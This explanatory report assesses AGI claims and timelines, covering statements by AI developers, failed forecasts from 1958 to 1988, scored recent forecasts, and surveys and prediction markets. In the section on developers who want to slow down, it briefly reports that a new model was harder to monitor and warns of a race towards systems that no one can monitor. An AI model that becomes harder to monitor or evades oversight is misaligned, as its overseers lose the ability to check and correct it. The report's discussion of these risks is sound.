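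Under Huang's version of the test, an AI could qualify with one lucky product. It wouldn't have to keep customers, train staff or remember what went wrong last year, though running a lasting company requires all three. On an earnings call that summer, Huang dismissed the AGI milestone as senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). But most people would call a system that reaches human level only on certain tasks narrow AI.

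The investor Marc Andreessen also said in 2026 that AGI had arrived, and credited several companies' models. His reason, quoted in TechRadar, was that 99% of the time AI gives him a better answer than almost any expert he could ask. Even if that is accurate, it is evidence of how well AI answers questions rather than of whether it can do a job.

### Which statements anyone can check

No one can settle a claim that AGI exists until the person making it says what would count against it. Forecasts of AGI by a certain date will run into the same problem when that date arrives. In 2029, Hassabis and his critics could agree on everything the best system can do and still disagree about whether it has the full cognitive range of the brain.

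A specific achievement is easier to check. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders could test it on unpublished research questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did with earlier agents. But the result will depend on how much human help the company allows and who grades the work. OpenAI had an earlier goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced on time that it had succeeded, but it relied on its own measurements. Because its agents still needed frequent human help, a stricter judge could have marked the goal as missed. The 2028 goal would be more informative if OpenAI published the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted amount of human help in advance.

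In NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, Amodei also predicts that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. New drugs take 10 to 12 years to develop, and most of that time is spent testing them in animals and people. At the usual pace, a drug that entered development today would reach patients in 2036 at the earliest. The forecast therefore requires much faster testing as well as faster discovery. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, called such timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies and none had produced a working drug on its own.

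### Forecasts from 1958 to 1988

Confident forecasts of human-level AI are almost as old as the field. The examples below come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website. It lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI forecasts come true.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | Happened in 1997 |
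| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Did not happen |
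| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Did not happen |

The chess forecast is the only one that clearly came true, though it took 39 years instead of the predicted ten. It is also the only one about a single well-defined task. The others describe machines that can do something close to the full range of human cognitive tasks, and they remain unfulfilled or disputed long after their deadlines.

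Simon and Minsky helped found AI, and both won the Turing Award, so their predictions didn't fail for lack of expertise. Early programs could prove theorems and play board games, which people find hard, so it seemed natural to expect that programs would soon do what people find easy. That inference failed because tasks that are easy for people can be very hard for computers, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

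The failure of earlier predictions is only weak evidence against today's forecasts, because developers in 2026 have a measured trend to extrapolate and programs that can do a day's office work, and Simon had neither. But they could still repeat his mistake if they judge progress toward AGI by the tasks their own systems do best, such as coding and mathematics.

### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

More recent forecasts have had mixed results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent ones and had settled five by August 2026. The only one that came true was that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did that year with 35 points out of 42. The four the site marked as missed were an old forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and one each from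 Musk, Altman and Amodei.

Musk suggested in April 2024 that AI would be more capable than any individual human by the end of 2025. If he meant better at everything, he was clearly wrong: GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and the first AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low. It is too early to judge his larger forecast, that AI would surpass all humans combined.

Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, a forecast so hedged that it is difficult to get wrong. The best agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard that year, so it is fair to call the forecast wrong if "join the workforce" means doing a job alone. If it means helping programmers with their jobs, he was at least partly right.

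In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger lists this prediction as missed too. By April 2026, the software company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90% of its code changes as written by AI, so the forecast came true there about seven months late. Most other companies probably took longer, because this one had pushed its engineers to double their output. Still, an error of a few months is much smaller than Simon's.

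Only one of the five forecasts came true, which is a poor record, but five are too few to estimate a success rate. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72% (95% confidence interval). They aren't random, because the Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, and those with short deadlines fail first. A wrong forecast of AGI for 2025 already counts as a miss, years before anyone can judge a forecast for 2035.

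Developers have also been too cautious at times, especially about revenue. Altman says that in early 2025 OpenAI worried its revenue wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it was buying, so it expanded into consumer apps and media in case it needed other uses for its processors. He says he now finds that worry absurd, because the industry's revenue grew faster than anyone expected.

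Critics have also made some correct predictions. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and R&D World reports a considerable backlash at its launch. But users' disappointment doesn't necessarily mean that progress was slow. On METR's measure, GPT-5 could complete tasks more than three times as long as those the best model from six months earlier in the same table could complete.

### What developers know that others don't

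Developers can test models months before anyone else. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI already had an internal model stronger than Astra, the one behind the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, so anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by Astra alone would have underestimated it. When Hassabis moves his predicted date for AGI earlier, he may have seen something that the public hasn't.

Access to unreleased models probably helps developers mainly with short-term forecasts. These models show what companies are likely to sell over the next several months, but a forecast for 2029 also depends on models that don't exist yet, so developers have to extrapolate like everyone else. Developers also know more about their own successes than about how their systems fail in other people's workplaces.

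Early access can even make a forecast worse. Altman said in the July interview that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and its upcoming models. People who work with a new system every day see its most impressive results first and may discover its weaknesses only when millions of customers start using it.

### What developers gain from saying it

Investors and customers pay more attention to a company that seems close to AGI. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, according to Mint. Huang sells the processors that other companies use to train their models. In his September post, he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 would soon come online. TechSpot wrote that he sounded as if he were trying to sell more chips.

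A financial interest doesn't make a statement false, but it does make the statement less informative. Suppose Huang would announce AGI 90% of the time if it existed, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI existed should then raise that to only 27% on hearing him:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

By the same reasoning, developers' inconvenient admissions deserve more weight. Huang's remark that his agents had no chance of building Nvidia and Brockman's concession that models still fail at some very basic tasks are both better evidence of AI's limits than Huang's declaration is of its abilities.

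Critics have interests too. Marcus has a public reputation as a sceptic and a bet to win. This is another reason to prefer tests that both sides accept in advance, as he and Brundage did.

### AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For years, declaring AGI could also have affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, received the right to use its technology, but the original agreement excluded AGI and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it. The definition based on $100 billion in profits reportedly came from the two companies' dealings, since a contract needs a measurable threshold.

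Under those terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had good reason to dispute such a declaration. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights, which now last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

In March 2026, Jacobs was still describing contract clauses that depended on AGI. But at the Astra briefing, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. No one had to verify his September 2026 statement welcoming reporters to the AGI era, so it deserves less weight than a formal declaration under the October 2025 terms, which would have gone to a panel that could reject it.

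### Developers who want to slow down

Many of the same people warn that the technology is dangerous. Hassabis calls the risks profound, but says the future is "not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana". OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of a possible race towards systems that no one can monitor.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed. Altman had sounded different in July, when he called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to push back against them.

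AI developers' warnings about their products can also serve as advertising, because a product that might endanger the world must be powerful. Decisions that cost a company money are more convincing, since a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to give up sales. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety testing, and Live Science reports that the company later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

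Hassabis's estimate of two to three years depends partly on what Google DeepMind and its competitors choose to do. If the leading companies slow down together, AGI will probably arrive later than their present rate of progress suggests, and if they keep racing, it could come sooner.

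## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Surveys and forecasting panels collect predictions mostly from people who don't run AI companies. Their median dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098, and most are later than the dates company leaders give. Much of the spread is because each organisation asks about a different milestone.

### The forecasts side by side

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round of a survey that AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

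The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). It published the panel's predicted dates for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025.

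| Respondents | Answered | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
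| The same panel: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus: about 1,800 volunteers | October 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes four tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus: about 1,900 volunteers | October 2026 | One "general" system passes harder tests | November 2030 |
| Cybernews: 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including ones it wasn't trained for | Three to five years away |
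| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI surpasses people at almost all cognitive work | 2027 (most likely course, not a median) |

The condition on the panel's dates makes them look earlier than they are. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only if they do. The overall chance reaches 50% when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.5/0.8). Experts put 50% of it before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. (This is approximate, because the figures are medians of separate answers.)

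The panel's definition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition, which covers physical work and allows no exceptions, yet the panel gives a later date. So the choice of respondents must matter as well as the wording. An earlier report on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

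*AI 2027* describes the scenario its writers thought most likely. A median forecast usually falls later than the most likely date, because AI could arrive much later than that date but only a little earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the events it describes for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

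### One system, four tests

Of all these forecasts, the Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" comes closest to the claim that no AI system can do several human-level tasks at once. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it in January 2020. According to an early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, "a single unified software system" must be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person finds easy:

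1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers
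4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

"Unified" rules out a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while playing the game, though Metaculus says it doesn't mean this as an extra ability. Talking during play is a mild form of concurrency. Otherwise the question is about breadth, and four tasks are too few to show much about whether a system can handle the full range of human cognitive tasks.

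The question can resolve through a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges approve it much later.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in February 2026 that models had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. All three are open to challenge:

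- GPT-4.5 convinced most of its judges, but in conversations of five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest criterion because it is the only adversarial one.
- GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande, the example that Metaculus gives of a robust set, in OpenAI's own tests.
- GPT-4 may well have seen more than ten SAT papers in its training data.

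Newer models are much stronger, and one of them could probably meet all three criteria. The question may remain open mainly because nobody has given one system all four tests under the stated conditions. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 makes the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, look feasible. But the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for each move and are given to the model as text, whereas Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time and the player has to read the screen.

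The table shows how the median forecast changed over time, using archived copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and the site's question lists.

| Date of forecast | Median | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
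| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

From October 2025 to June 2026, the forecast date on Metaculus moved later as fast as time passed. Over the next four months, it moved nearly ten months closer. During that time, Claude Opus 5 and Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games.

In late October 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Because the date of public description counts, they apparently thought a system already announced, such as Astra, might turn out to qualify. Some of the 25% may also come from forecasters who hadn't updated their old predictions.

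The question about the first "general" system sets stricter criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio and to complete a complex manual task. Metaculus users expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median date for the "general" system. Different users answered each question, and the medians don't have to be consistent with each other, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat any of these dates as very precise.

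### All tasks or all occupations

The 2023 AI Impacts survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), provides the clearest evidence that a question's wording affects forecasts. The 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but for all occupations becoming fully automatable, they put the same chance at 2116, 69 years later. In the December 2024 answers, the gap was still 56 years.

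These dates are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every task in every occupation. The survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and question framing may contribute. Respondents may picture particular jobs that seem hard to automate, such as surgery, when asked about "all occupations", but think of typical tasks when asked about "every task". They may also confuse whether machines could do a job with whether society would let them.

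Neither date is obviously the right one. Anyone who cites 2042 as the researchers' forecast should also mention 2098.

The Forecasting Research Institute's wording has a different problem, because its date depends on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who already thought in spring 2026 that AGI existed should still have given a later year if they expected the other panelists to take longer to agree.

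### Whether present methods are enough

Some surveys asked researchers about methods instead of dates. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% considered this unlikely or very unlikely.

The answer depends on what counts as a current approach. If a company reached AGI by adding a new kind of memory to a language model, both the 76% and many of those who disagreed with them could say they had been right. The report came out in March 2025, before GPT-5.

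In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds.

Respondents can believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. In the same poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said a breakthrough was needed, at least 18% of respondents must be in both groups. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

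The 22.3% were responding to a definition that requires "a wide range" of tasks rather than nearly all tasks. Someone could agree that AGI exists in this sense and still accept that no system can do every task.

### Forecasts that have come due

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had moved their AGI dates earlier in recent years and none seemed especially reliable. Forecasts of smaller milestones can already be scored, unlike forecasts of AGI. The first row below comes from Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and Todd collected most of the other rows.

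| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, AI experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a proposed proof in September 2026, not yet confirmed |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
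| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus' median was once 18 October 2025 | No system had qualified by October 2026 |

The forecasts were too cautious in most of these cases. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, made the same mistake and gives two reasons. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the next step to add another two points will guess far too low.

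The mathematics forecast also depends on wording. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set that includes Navier–Stokes. That is much more optimistic than the 2054 forecast, but it also counts assistance, which is easier than solving a problem outright.

Forecasters have overestimated progress too. The Metaculus median in the last row comes from *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market that recorded the median when it opened. One bettor wagered against weak AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Good forecasters should expect an event to arrive after their median date half the time, so a missed median isn't a serious error by itself.

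Even specific forecasts can be hard to score. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer she decided she had been wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous, as she explains in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026).

The forecasters' error on mathematics does not justify moving every AGI date earlier by the same amount. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so results on freelance projects are more relevant than results on mathematics problems.

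### Who answered, and when

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the previous round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but these rates can't show whether people who expect AGI soon are more likely to reply.

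The team thinks its survey probably under-represents employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. Including more of these employees might well produce earlier dates. They know more about unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in the answer.

A bigger problem is that the answers are old. AI Impacts' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so it was getting earlier quickly even before GPT-5. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

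Only the Cybernews and Metaculus figures come from after Astra's release, and they are among the earliest forecasts in the table. But neither group is a representative sample of researchers, so comparing them with the other surveys can't show how much Astra changed people's minds. Metaculus' history is more useful because its users answer the same question throughout. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, their median forecast for the harder "general" system was June 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026. By late October 2026, it was November 2030.
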